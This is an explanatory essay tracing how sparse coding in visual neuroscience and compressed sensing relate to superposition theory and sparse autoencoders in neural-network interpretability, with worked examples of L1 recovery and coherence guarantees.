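# How sparse coding and compressed sensing led to superposition theory and sparse autoencoders in interpretability

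## Activations, features and what counts as borrowing

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Since 2020, much of the field has centred on superposition and sparse autoencoders. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to separate those properties. Both ideas look a lot like older work. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a model of vision in which a few active neurons out of many describe each image. In the 2000s mathematicians and engineers working on compressed sensing proved when one can rebuild a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a short list of measurements.

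Hardly anyone disputes that superposition theory and sparse autoencoders resemble earlier work on sparse coding and compressed sensing. It is less clear whether interpretability researchers inherited these ideas from neuroscience and signal processing or arrived at them independently. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some vocabulary and one equation, which all of these fields share.

### Neurons, activation vectors and features

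A neural network processes its input in layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron's output is called its activation, and the list of all the activations in a layer for one input is the layer's activation vector. A layer with 512 neurons therefore turns each input into a point in a 512-dimensional space, with one coordinate per neuron.

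A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a passage in Arabic script. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In*, an essay about the image-recognition network InceptionV1, that features correspond to directions in activation space. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. In a layer of two neurons, the first neuron is the direction (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). A feature could also lie along (0.6, 0.8), so that its presence raises the activations of both neurons, the second more than the first.

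Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features. InceptionV1 contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and his co-authors found no subtle feature that these share, such as a symmetrical shape with two round spots. They used feature visualisation, in which an optimiser changes the pixels of an image until the neuron fires strongly, so whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. The images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret,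 because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Suppose that in the two-neuron layer a cat feature lies along (0.6, 0.8) and a car feature along (0.8, −0.6). There are no more features than neurons, and the two directions are at right angles, so a later layer can read either feature without interference from the other. Yet the first neuron's activation rises for both cats and cars. More generally, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that every neuron can take part in representing every input without any superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

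The word "feature" has never had a settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and wrote with one in mind, that a feature is roughly anything a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to, though they said they were not very attached to it. The survey defines a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. This definition includes curved and multi-dimensional structures. Barez and colleagues cite counterexamples to the linear view, in which each feature is a single direction, so they treat it as a useful approximation for some settings. The comparison with the older fields depends on the linear view, so "feature" means a direction from here on unless the text specifies otherwise.

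### The shared equation

If features are directions, then an activation vector is a sum of the directions that are present, each scaled by its strength:

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the data vector, with $n$ entries, one per neuron. Each $d_i$ is a direction, also with $n$ entries and usually scaled to length one. The number $f_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ in $x$, and $m$ is the number of directions available. The directions are fixed, and only the strengths change from input to input. We write ≈ because the sum can leave a remainder. The set of directions is called the dictionary, each $d_i$ is an atom, and the list of strengths $(f_1, \dots, f_m)$ is the code of $x$.

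Bricken and colleagues add a baseline vector $b$ that is the same for all inputs, and say that the decomposition "is not new", since dictionary learning commonly uses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the same equation in matrix form, $a \approx Dz + b$, and identifies it as the template of classical sparse coding, with activations in place of images or sounds. Fields differ in what the symbols mean and in which of them the researcher knows at the start.

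| Field | $x$ | $d_i$ | $f_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding in neuroscience | pixels of an image patch | image patterns, learned from data | activity of neuron $i$ |
| Compressed sensing | measurements | measurement directions, known in advance | unknown entries of the sparse vector |
| Interpretability | activation vector of a network | feature directions, unknown | strength of feature $i$ |

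In this table, neurons are the strengths $f_i$ in the neuroscience model but the entries of $x$ in interpretability. Elhage and colleagues point out this reversal, as does a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse code in neuroscience therefore means that few neurons fire, while in interpretability it means that few features are present, even though every neuron in the layer may be active.

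A code is sparse when few of its entries are non-zero. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the data has dimensions ($m > n$). Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. The smallest is not overcomplete, and the largest has 256 atoms per neuron.

An overcomplete dictionary can represent the same vector in infinitely many ways, and sparsity is the usual criterion for choosing among them. Take the vector $x = (1.2, 1.6)$ and a dictionary of three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both rebuild $x$ exactly, as do infinitely many blends of the two, so choosing one requires a further assumption. A researcher who has reason to think that few features are present at a time will choose (0, 0, 2), which uses only one atom, but this choice is only as well justified as the assumption of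 sparsity.

### L0 and L1

Two common measures of a code's sparsity are L0 and L1. L0, written $\|f\|_0$, counts the non-zero entries. L1, written $\|f\|_1$, adds up their absolute values. For the five-entry code (0, 3, 0, −0.5, 0), L0 is 2 and L1 is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5.

L0 matches the definition of sparsity, but it is difficult to minimise. If the −0.5 changes to −0.4, L0 is still 2, and it drops to 1 only when the entry reaches exactly zero. L1 falls immediately, from 3.5 to 3.4. Researchers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers a penalty. The derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no such direction, and Barez and colleagues give this as the reason the standard sparse autoencoder uses L1. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a paper on extracting features with an older algorithm called matching pursuit,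 points out that searching directly for the smallest count is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

L1 is a stand-in for the number of nonzero entries, though, and the two measures can disagree. The code (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) also has an L1 of 3.5, but none of its entries is zero. L1 also falls when entries shrink, even if none of them becomes zero. Halving every entry of a code and doubling the length of every atom halves L1 without changing the weighted sum of the atoms or making the code sparser. Fixing the atoms at length one prevents this. The code with the lowest L1 is all zeros, so methods that use L1 add a second penalty for failing to rebuild $x$, and the researcher has to choose the balance between the two penalties.

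### Borrowed, reinvented, linked afterwards

Published accounts of where these ideas came from don't obviously agree. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders are "built directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning". *Scaling Monosemanticity* dates that line of research from a paper by Olshausen and Field. But the essay in which Olah and colleagues applied the name "superposition" to neurons cites no work on sparse coding or compressed sensing among its 44 references.

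These facts are compatible, because the essay proposed a hypothesis in 2020 and the later statements are about a method that researchers subsequently applied to it. A single verdict on the whole field would still be a mistake, since the name, the hypothesis, the mathematics and the algorithm may each have a different history.

An idea counts as borrowed if the researchers knowingly took it from an older field. It counts as reinvented if they arrived at it again without using the older work, and as linked afterwards if someone connected it to that work after the idea had been developed.

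Reinvention is the hardest of these to establish, because it is a claim about what people did not know, and papers seldom record that. "Linked afterwards" is a weaker claim about the order of events, and it leaves open whether the originators had the older work in mind. Elhage and colleagues, for example, added a list of connections to earlier research after publishing and credited the readers who had pointed them out. *From Flat to Hierarchical* gives a broader example, noting that many techniques for extracting concepts from neural networks turned out, on later analysis, to be sparse coding methods. Such a finding establishes which work came first, but it doesn't show that the later work derived from the earlier, since two groups can arrive at the same factorisation independently. A shared topic is much weaker evidence than a shared technical result.

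### Four kinds of evidence

The most obvious evidence of borrowing is a citation that dates from the idea's first publication. It shows that the authors knew the older work by then and thought it relevant, but not that the older work gave them the idea, because people fill in references while writing up, often at someone else's suggestion. A missing citation proves even less. Olah and colleagues cite Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 study of the cat's visual cortex, so they were reading some neuroscience. They don't mention sparse coding, which may mean that they didn't have it in mind, or just that a short passage on superposition didn't seem to need it. Online papers can also be revised after their stated publication date. *Toy Models of Superposition* is dated September 2022, but it now also discusses later experiments, prompted by the first version, by Lee Sharkey and co-workers at Conjecture,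 an AI safety company. A reference in such a paper may therefore have been added after the stated date.

Records of personal contact can fill some of the gaps that reference lists leave. The same 2020 essay that cites no sparse coding thanks Bruno Olshausen, among others, for comments and support, and a historical note at the end records an informal presentation at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. The group can hardly have worked in isolation from sparse coding researchers, but the acknowledgement doesn't show what they discussed or who influenced whom. Where Olah and his co-authors do give details, the subject isn't sparse coding. In 2019 the neuroscientist Brian Wandell pressed them on the weaknesses of tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a property of the stimulus, and on the importance of studying neurons in families. The wording of an acknowledgement sometimes shows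 the order of events. Elhage and colleagues thank Alex Dimakis and Piotr Indyk, both computer scientists, for discussing "these results" and how they might connect to the computer scientists' own area, which means the group already had results when those talks took place.

Reuse of an algorithm is easier to trace, because the steps can be compared. Bricken and colleagues report that they tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before they settled on a sparse autoencoder. Conjecture's researchers write in their interim report that Anthropic's results on superposition prompted their search, and they describe their method as sparse coding. Their question therefore came from interpretability, while their tool, at least by name, came from outside it. Such evidence bears only on the origin of the tool, not on the origin of the hypothesis. Borrowing is also harder to establish when the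 algorithm is simple. Most machine-learning researchers already know the parts of an autoencoder with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty, and someone could assemble one without reading a paper on sparse coding. New names can make the history harder to trace too. *From Flat to Hierarchical* identifies JumpReLU, a recent component of sparse autoencoders, with the older operation of hard thresholding, which sets every value below a cut-off to zero, but the shared formula doesn't show whether its recent users borrowed it or rediscovered it.

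Elhage and colleagues took a bound from compressed sensing on how many measurements one needs to recover a sparse vector, and turned it into an upper limit on how much superposition their small test networks can have. There is no serious doubt that they borrowed this piece of mathematics, since nobody reuses a theorem by accident. But the theorem doesn't show when they formed the superposition hypothesis, because a researcher with a finished idea can go looking for a result that constrains it. Their list of contributions credits co-authors Nicholas Schiefer and Dawn Drain with having "clarified our understanding of the connection to compressed sensing". This suggests that the team had already noticed the connection and came to understand it better during the work, though one line is weak evidence for the order of events. The theorem also rests on assumptions that a trained network may not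 satisfy, and Elhage and colleagues call the connection "not entirely straightforward".

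## Sparse coding in visual neuroscience

Neuroscientists came to sparse coding by asking how many neurons represent any one thing. It could be a single neuron, about half the neurons in a brain area, or a small group in between. This number affects how many things a population of neurons can represent and how easily other neurons can use the representation.

### Local, dense and sparse codes

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) compares codes using coloured shapes, an example he borrows from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. One version of it has sixteen objects, made up of four shapes in four colours, and neurons that are either on or off.

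Suppose a population of neurons has to represent sixteen objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. A local code has one neuron per object, so it needs sixteen neurons and switches on one at a time. A dense code uses every pattern of on and off, so four neurons are just enough, with 2⁴ = 16 patterns and half of the neurons on, on average. A sparse code can use eight neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and switch on two at a time, such as "red" and "square" for a red square. Here a quarter of the neurons are on, but the fraction can be much smaller in a larger population. With 100 neurons, a sparse code that has five on at a time has about 75 million patterns, compared with 100 for a local code and about 10³⁰ for a dense code.

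The codes also differ in what a later neuron can do with them. Suppose an animal learns that red squares and red circles are edible. With the local code, this learning doesn't carry over to red triangles, because they have their own neuron. With the colour-and-shape code, the animal can extend it to red triangles just by strengthening the connection from the "red" neuron. With the dense code, if the patterns are arbitrary, usually no weighted sum of the four neurons' activities picks out all the red objects and nothing else.

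The ranking reverses when two objects are shown at once. The local code represents any combination unambiguously. In the dense code, two overlaid patterns can look like the pattern for a different object. The colour-and-shape code is also ambiguous, because a red square next to a blue circle activates the same four neurons as a red circle next to a blue square.

In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák (2002) rates the three codes on these and other properties. The first two rows below come from the coloured shapes, and the others give his ratings.

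| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons for sixteen objects | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Fraction of neurons on | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 on average |
| Capacity | very low | high | very high |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation | none | good | good |
| Interference | none | controlled | strong |
| Items represented at once | unlimited | several | one |

He rates generalisation in dense codes as "good", but adds that it often takes the form of unwanted interference between patterns. Olah doubts that the codes belong on a single scale. The colour-and-shape code saves neurons by combining reusable properties, whereas the dense code saves them by packing in unrelated items, which Olah calls superposition.

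Sparseness by itself doesn't give the neurons a meaning. Eight neurons form 28 pairs, and one could assign sixteen of those pairs to the sixteen objects at random. That code would be as sparse as the colour-and-shape code, but no neuron in it would mean "red". Földiák considers what the parts of a code stand for "a much more significant question" than how sparse the code is.

### Why few active neurons

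The physiologist Horace Barlow made an early and influential argument for sparse coding in *Single Units and Sensation* (Barlow, 1972). One of his five "dogmas" about neurons and perception holds that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. The idea grew out of his work in the 1950s on redundancy, the predictable part of sensory signals. Barlow (2001) later recalled that the psychologist Fred Attneave had published the same main idea in 1954, and that he learned of this only when he presented his own version to a discussion group in Cambridge.

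Barlow's economy is in the number of active neurons, not the total number. According to Földiák, the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, has about a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres. Such a large population makes sense if each neuron is specialised and silent most of the time, but it would be hard to explain if the brain minimised its total number of neurons.

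Sparse coding also saves energy, because a neuron uses energy each time it fires. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, suggest that a sensible code would use few active neurons for common things and more for rare ones, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter E. Olshausen and Field (2004), in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, list energy savings as one of four advantages, along with greater storage in associative memories, a more explicit representation of the structure in natural signals, and easier readout by later stages of processing.

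I'd put limited weight on the energy argument.

The need to save energy favours low activity, but it doesn't determine which code a brain should use. A brain whose neurons never fired would use the least energy, and assigning pairs of neurons to objects at random would use no more energy than a meaningful assignment.

*What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) measured how sparsely different filters respond to 55 natural scenes. A filter here is a pattern of light and dark that one multiplies with an image to get a single number. David Field measured sparseness by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values lie near zero and a few lie far out. He found that kurtosis peaked when the filters' bandwidths, the range of stripe widths each filter responds to, matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

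Field traced this sparseness to the phases of the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the phase of each wave determines where its crests fall. An edge appears where waves of many wavelengths line up. Scrambling the phases removes the edges but leaves the strength of each wave unchanged. The match with cortical cells is suggestive, but Field compared filters that already resembled those cells, so his result left open whether sparseness alone would produce such filters from a random start.

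### Olshausen and Field's model

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) learned filters from images to explain the simple cells of V1. A simple cell's receptive field is the pattern of light that drives it. These receptive fields are localised (confined to a small part of the visual field), oriented (tuned to edges at a particular angle) and bandpass (tuned to a limited range of stripe widths).

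Earlier attempts had used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. On image patches, it produces patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them look nothing like receptive fields. Olshausen and Field also ran it on images with scrambled phases, and the components looked identical. The method depends only on how pairs of pixels vary together, so it doesn't capture the phase alignment that produces edges.

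Their model uses the shared equation of the previous section, with an image patch as $x$, image patterns as the atoms $d_i$ and neural activities as the strengths $f_i$. They call the sum a "linear superposition", but only in the ordinary mathematical sense of a weighted sum. The shared word is no evidence of a link to the superposition hypothesis. The model learns by lowering this loss:

$$E = \Big\|x - \sum_i f_i\, d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{f_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

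The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term penalises activity that is spread over many atoms. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $\sigma$ sets the scale of the activities. Olshausen and Field tried $|u|$, $\log(1+u^2)$ and $-e^{-u^2}$ for $S(u)$, with similar results. Using $|u|$ gives the L1 penalty.

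The codes (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have nearly the same sum of squares, but with $\log(1+u^2)$ and $\sigma = 1$, the penalty is 1.39 for the first and about 1.10 for the second. The penalty is therefore lower when one atom carries all the squared activity than when two atoms share it.

Training alternates between a fast loop and a slow one. The fast loop holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the best code for one patch. Each strength changes according to

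$$\frac{df_i}{dt} = d_i \cdot x \;-\; \sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)\, f_j \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\, S'\!\left(\frac{f_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

until it settles. The term $d_i \cdot x$ is the match between the atom and the patch, and it drives the strength up. The sum subtracts whatever the active atoms already account for, in proportion to their overlap with atom $i$. The last term pulls the strength towards zero.

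The subtraction makes overlapping atoms compete. In the earlier example, the patch $x = (1.2, 1.6)$ has matches of 1.2, 1.6 and 2 with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), so all three would be active in a plain bank of filters. If the atom (0.6, 0.8) reaches strength 2, it subtracts 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from the drive of (1, 0), which it overlaps by 0.6, and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from the drive of (0, 1), which it overlaps by 0.8. Both are left with no drive. With an L1 penalty, the strength of (0.6, 0.8) settles slightly below 2, which leaves the other two atoms a small drive. That drive is too weak to overcome the penalty, so they stay at exactly zero.

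The slow loop changes the dictionary. After every 100 patches, the algorithm adjusts each atom by

$$\Delta d_i = \eta\,\big\langle f_i\,(x - \hat{x})\big\rangle$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt patch, $\eta$ is a small step size and the angle brackets mean an average over the patches. Each atom moves towards the part of the image that the code failed to rebuild, and it moves most for patches in which it was strongly active. The algorithm also rescales the atoms to keep the variance of the strengths equal, so it can't lower the penalty just by lengthening them.

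Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images with known components. They built one set from sparse pixels, one from sparse gratings and one from overlapping Gabor functions, which are short stretches of wave that fade out at the edges. The algorithm recovered the components in each case from random starting atoms, which shows that it doesn't produce edges regardless of the data.

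They then used ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. They filtered the photographs to balance coarse and fine detail and to remove the finest detail. The dictionary had 192 atoms for patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and it stabilized after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

Nearly all of the learned atoms were localised, oriented and selective for scale, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and sizes. Training raised the kurtosis of the activity from 7 to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. The activity was fairly sparse even before training, when the atoms were random, because the fast loop penalises activity that isn't sparse.

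The atoms resemble simple cells qualitatively, but their measurements match less closely. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency). They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells. Olshausen and Field called these values reasonably similar. They concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They didn't claim to account for other properties, such as selectivity for the direction of movement, and left the strongly non-linear responses of later visual areas as an open problem.

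They cited several learning algorithms built on similar principles and thought all of them could probably produce results like theirs. One was a network Földiák published in 1990, in which neurons learn a sparse code by inhibiting neighbours that tend to fire at the same time.

### Why the dictionary became overcomplete

The 1996 algorithm allowed overcomplete dictionaries, but the main experiment used fewer atoms than pixels. Filtering also left each patch with fewer meaningful dimensions than pixels, so comparing atoms with pixels doesn't show how complete the dictionary was. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, focused mainly on the overcomplete case and asked whether V1 uses such a code.

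One reason to expect this is that V1 has many more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. Another is that edges in images can fall at any position and angle. A small dictionary will often lack an atom that fits a given edge, so the code has to combine several poorly fitting ones. A larger dictionary is more likely to have an atom close to the right position and angle, so the code can be sparser.

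With the extra atoms, many codes can represent the same patch, and the sparseness penalty determines which one is used. A model neuron's response therefore depends not only on how well the image matches its atom, as in a linear model, but also on whether another atom matches better. Olshausen and Field thought this might explain the mild non-linearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells. Besides the shape of the filters, the theory now also predicted that neurons with overlapping preferences would suppress one another in response to natural images.

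### Sparse causes and sparse neurons

The sparseness penalty is mathematically equivalent to a prior probability, an assumption made before seeing the patch about which codes are likely. Olshausen and Field point out that $\log(1+u^2)$ corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. As a prior, the penalty describes the world, in which any particular ingredient is usually absent from an image. It can also be read as discouraging neurons from firing, in which case it describes the brain.

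In the lecture notes *Sparse coding*, Braun (2020) distinguishes sparseness, treated as a statistical property of natural stimuli, from sparse coding, treated as a hypothesis about the sensory cortex. Neither claim implies the other. The light receptors of the eye respond to the same natural scenes as the cortex does, yet Földiák gives them as an example of a dense code. The random pairs in the coloured-shapes example are sparse but don't represent any property of the objects.

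Sparse coding in the brain is hard to test directly. Sparseness is a property of a whole population at one moment, but when Földiák reviewed the evidence in 2002, most physiologists could record only one or a few neurons at a time. They could instead measure how selective a neuron was across many stimuli. Average selectivity and average sparseness are equal if one counts neurons as on or off, but they can differ under other measures. Selective neurons can also all respond to the same rare stimulus, which would then produce dense activity.

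Földiák's most immediate evidence is that physiologists struggle to find stimuli that drive cortical neurons at all, which suggests that most of these neurons are silent most of the time. But researchers with limited time tend to abandon a neuron that responds to nothing they show it, so the data may leave out the most selective neurons. Conversely, a neuron that responds to only one of the tested stimuli may seem more selective than it is, because it might respond to many that nobody tried.

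In 2000, William Vinje and Jack Gallant recorded from V1 in awake macaques while showing them image sequences that imitated the free viewing of natural scenes. When the images extended beyond the small region that drives a neuron directly, the neurons became more selective. This is roughly what one would expect if neurons compete to represent an image, since a wider image engages more of them. Földiák cites the study as part of the evidence that the visual system uses sparse coding. The study is better evidence for suppression between neurons than for the particular loss function used in sparse coding, because other models also have neurons that inhibit their neighbours.

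The match between filters and receptive fields is also weaker evidence than it first seemed. In 2002 Dario Ringach found that measured receptive fields in macaque V1 were more varied than the fairly uniform edge detectors of the early models, and included blob-like fields. A different form of sparseness can reproduce much of this variety, so the mismatch is evidence against the early penalties more than against sparse coding in general. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, reports that networks trained to reconstruct small photographs developed both sparse activity and Gabor-like filters when he added noise during training. If noise alone can produce such filters, finding them in the brain doesn't show that the brain minimises a sparseness penalty.

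In a 2005 review, *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, Olshausen and Field argued that much of what V1 does was still unexplained. They blamed this partly on biased sampling, since experimenters tend to record from the neurons that are easiest to detect and activate, and partly on a reliance on simplified stimuli such as bars and gratings. A standard picture of V1 based on such data is an unreliable test of any theory, including sparse coding.

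Even good evidence of sparse firing wouldn't show that each neuron stands for one thing. Földiák thinks much of the data from higher visual areas supports Barlow's view that neurons there signal meaningful features, such as faces and parts of objects. But he warns that a cell could have two or more preferred stimuli with quite different features. Such a cell would be close to what interpretability researchers now call a polysemantic neuron.

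The claim about the world is better supported, at least in a weak form. Field's measurements showed that natural images give sparse responses to suitable filters. Foldiak and Endres attribute this to an image of millions of pixels having relatively few causes, such as the objects in the scene and their positions. It doesn't follow that the atoms are those causes. An edge detector responds to the outline of a leaf, a shadow or a crack in a wall, so it captures a regularity that many different causes share. Olshausen and Field could compare the learned atoms with the ingredients they had put into their artificial tests, but nobody has a list of the true ingredients of natural images.

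## Compressed sensing: recovering sparse vectors when the directions are known

In compressed sensing, the researcher knows the directions and has to find only their strengths, whereas for natural images the directions are also unknown. The strengths form a vector $f$ with $n$ entries, at most $k of which are non-zero. The data are a vector $x$ of $m$ measurements, each a known weighted sum of the entries of $f$. In matrix form this is $x = Df$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and $m$ is smaller than $n$. (The letters $n$ and $m$ have swapped roles since the shared equation.) With fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many vectors fit the data, so recovering $f$ depends on its sparsity.

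In *Compressed Sensing*, Donoho (2006) asked why cameras and scanners should record a huge number of values when compression software then discards most of them with almost no visible loss. Compression works because an image has only a few large coefficients in a suitable basis, such as wavelets (short, localised waves). Donoho proposed measuring a smaller number of fixed random mixtures of the whole image and calculating the large coefficients from those measurements. The engineer chooses the mixtures and knows the basis, which together give $D$.

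### Three directions in a plane

A very small case shows most of what can go right or wrong. Take three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

There are three unknown strengths and two measurements. (Elhage and colleagues later found triangles like this one, among other arrangements, in their small networks.) The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same number $t$ to every entry of $f$ leaves $x$ unchanged. If the true code is (1, 1, 0), then $x = d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, and every code of the form $(1+t,\ 1+t,\ t)$ fits equally well.

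We can't reliably tell which directions are present in $x$ by taking its dot product with each one. For this $x$, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the largest in absolute value belongs to the one direction that is absent. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, warn against using such dot products as the strengths.

### Why exact search is out of reach

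The obvious approach is to look for the code with the fewest non-zero entries, which is the L0 problem from earlier. Candes and Tao (2004) write in *Decoding by Linear Programming* that, as far as they know, solving it essentially requires trying every subset of columns. With 1,000 unknowns and 10 active entries, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten columns.

Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, note that $2k+1$ random measurements determine a $k$-sparse vector uniquely. Suppose two different $k$-sparse vectors gave the same $x$. Their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and $D$ would send it to zero, so some $2k$ or fewer columns would be linearly dependent. With random columns of length $2k+1$, this practically never happens. However, finding the sparse vector is computationally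 hard, and a tractable method needs extra measurements.

### Minimising L1 instead

Chen, Donoho and Saunders called their method basis pursuit. Among all the codes that fit the data, it picks the one with the lowest L1:

$$\min_f \|f\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Df = x$$

To see why this favours zeros, suppose only the first entry is active, so the true code is (1, 0, 0) and the candidates are $(1+t,\ t,\ t)$. Their L1 norm is $|1+t| + 2|t|$. Lowering $t$ below zero takes one unit off the first term for every two units it adds to the second, so the minimum is at $t = 0$, the true code. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives $t = -1/3$ and the code (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), with every entry active. Squaring a small entry makes it much smaller, so minimising the sum of squares favours spreading the code over several entries, whereas the L1 norm counts even a small entry at its full absolute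 value.

Solving the L1 problem is also easy compared with exhaustive search. Writing each entry as the difference of two non-negative numbers turns the problem into a linear program, which good general methods can solve. Chen and his co-authors point out that this equivalence dates from the 1950s. The equivalence also explains some of the sparsity, because a linear program of this kind always has a solution with at most $m$ non-zero entries. This alone does not explain why the solution would have only the true $k$ non-zero entries.

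Their evidence was a series of worked examples. One signal combined six atoms, four of them close together in time and frequency, and basis pursuit found all six. Minimising the sum of squared coefficients spread the signal over many atoms. Matching pursuit, which adds the best-fitting atom one step at a time, failed to recover the close group correctly. On a signal made of two nearly equal frequencies, it first picked an atom with a frequency between the two, then used the later steps to correct that mistake.

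Chen and colleagues had the complete signal and wanted a sparse description of it, whereas Donoho wanted to avoid collecting the complete signal, but the algebra is the same. For noisy data, Chen and colleagues minimise a squared error plus a multiple of the L1 norm, which is Olshausen and Field's loss with the $|u|$ penalty and a fixed dictionary. They took the words "dictionary" and "atom" from Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang, who introduced matching pursuit. So signal processing researchers were already using the vocabulary of interpretability's sparse autoencoders in the 1990s.

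### The coherence guarantee

Coherence, written $\mu$, is the largest overlap between any two directions, measured as an absolute cosine. Donoho and Michael Elad published a guarantee for general dictionaries in 2003. If

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right)$$

then minimising L1 recovers every vector with at most $k$ non-zero entries.

The proof is short. Let $h$ be the difference between some other solution and the true $f$, so that $Dh = 0$. Taking the dot product with $d_i$ gives

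$$h_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, h_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |h_i| \le \mu\,\big(\|h\|_1 - |h_i|\big)$$

Therefore, no single entry can account for more than a fraction $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the L1 norm of $h$. Moving from $f$ to $f + h$ can reduce the L1 norm only on the $k$ active entries, and every other entry adds its full absolute value in $h$. If $k\mu/(1+\mu) < 1/2$, the active entries account for less than half of the L1 norm of $h$, so the move increases the total L1 norm. Rearranging this condition gives the guarantee.

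For the three directions, every pair has a cosine of −0.5, so the coherence is 0.5 and the guarantee requires $k < 1.5$, which covers only codes with one active entry. With two, recovery can fail. If the true code is (1, 1, 0), setting $t = -1$ gives (0, 0, −1), which has an L1 norm of 1, compared with 2 for the true code. Exhaustive search would also return the wrong code, since it is sparser. If the true code is (3, 1, 0), exhaustive search can't single it out, because (2, 0, −1) and (0, −2, −3) also fit with two active entries. Minimizing L1 gives the wrong code, (2, 0, −1), which has a norm of 3, compared with 4 for the true code.

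Recovery also depends on the signs of the entries. If the true vector is $(1, -1, 0)$, the candidates are $(1+t,\ -1+t,\ t)$, and any small nonzero $t$ raises the L1 norm from 2 to $2 + |t|$, so minimizing L1 recovers the true vector. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it has to hold for every $k$-sparse vector with the same $k$, including the worst one.

Now suppose the researcher knows that no strength can be negative. For the code (1, 1, 0), this rules out every $t$ below zero. The remaining candidates have L1 norm $2 + 3t$, which is smallest at $t = 0$, so minimizing the L1 norm recovers the pair. This works for any non-negative pair here. It fails once all three entries are active, since (1, 1, 1) gives $x = 0$, the same as when nothing is present.

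Coherence is easy to compute, but the guarantee built on it is weak. When the number of directions $n$ is much larger than the number of measurements $m$, the coherence can't fall below about $1/\sqrt m$. The guarantee therefore covers at most roughly $\sqrt m / 2$ active entries, which is 50 for 10,000 measurements.

### Restricted isometry

Working with Justin Romberg, Candes and Tao had already shown that for several kinds of random $D$, L1 finds the sparsest solution with very high probability when $k$ is at most of order $m/\log n$. This is far beyond the square root. In *Decoding by Linear Programming* they isolated a property of $D$ that accounts for the success. The restricted isometry constant $\delta_k$ is the smallest number for which

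$$(1-\delta_k)\,\|f\|^2 \;\le\; \|Df\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_k)\,\|f\|^2$$

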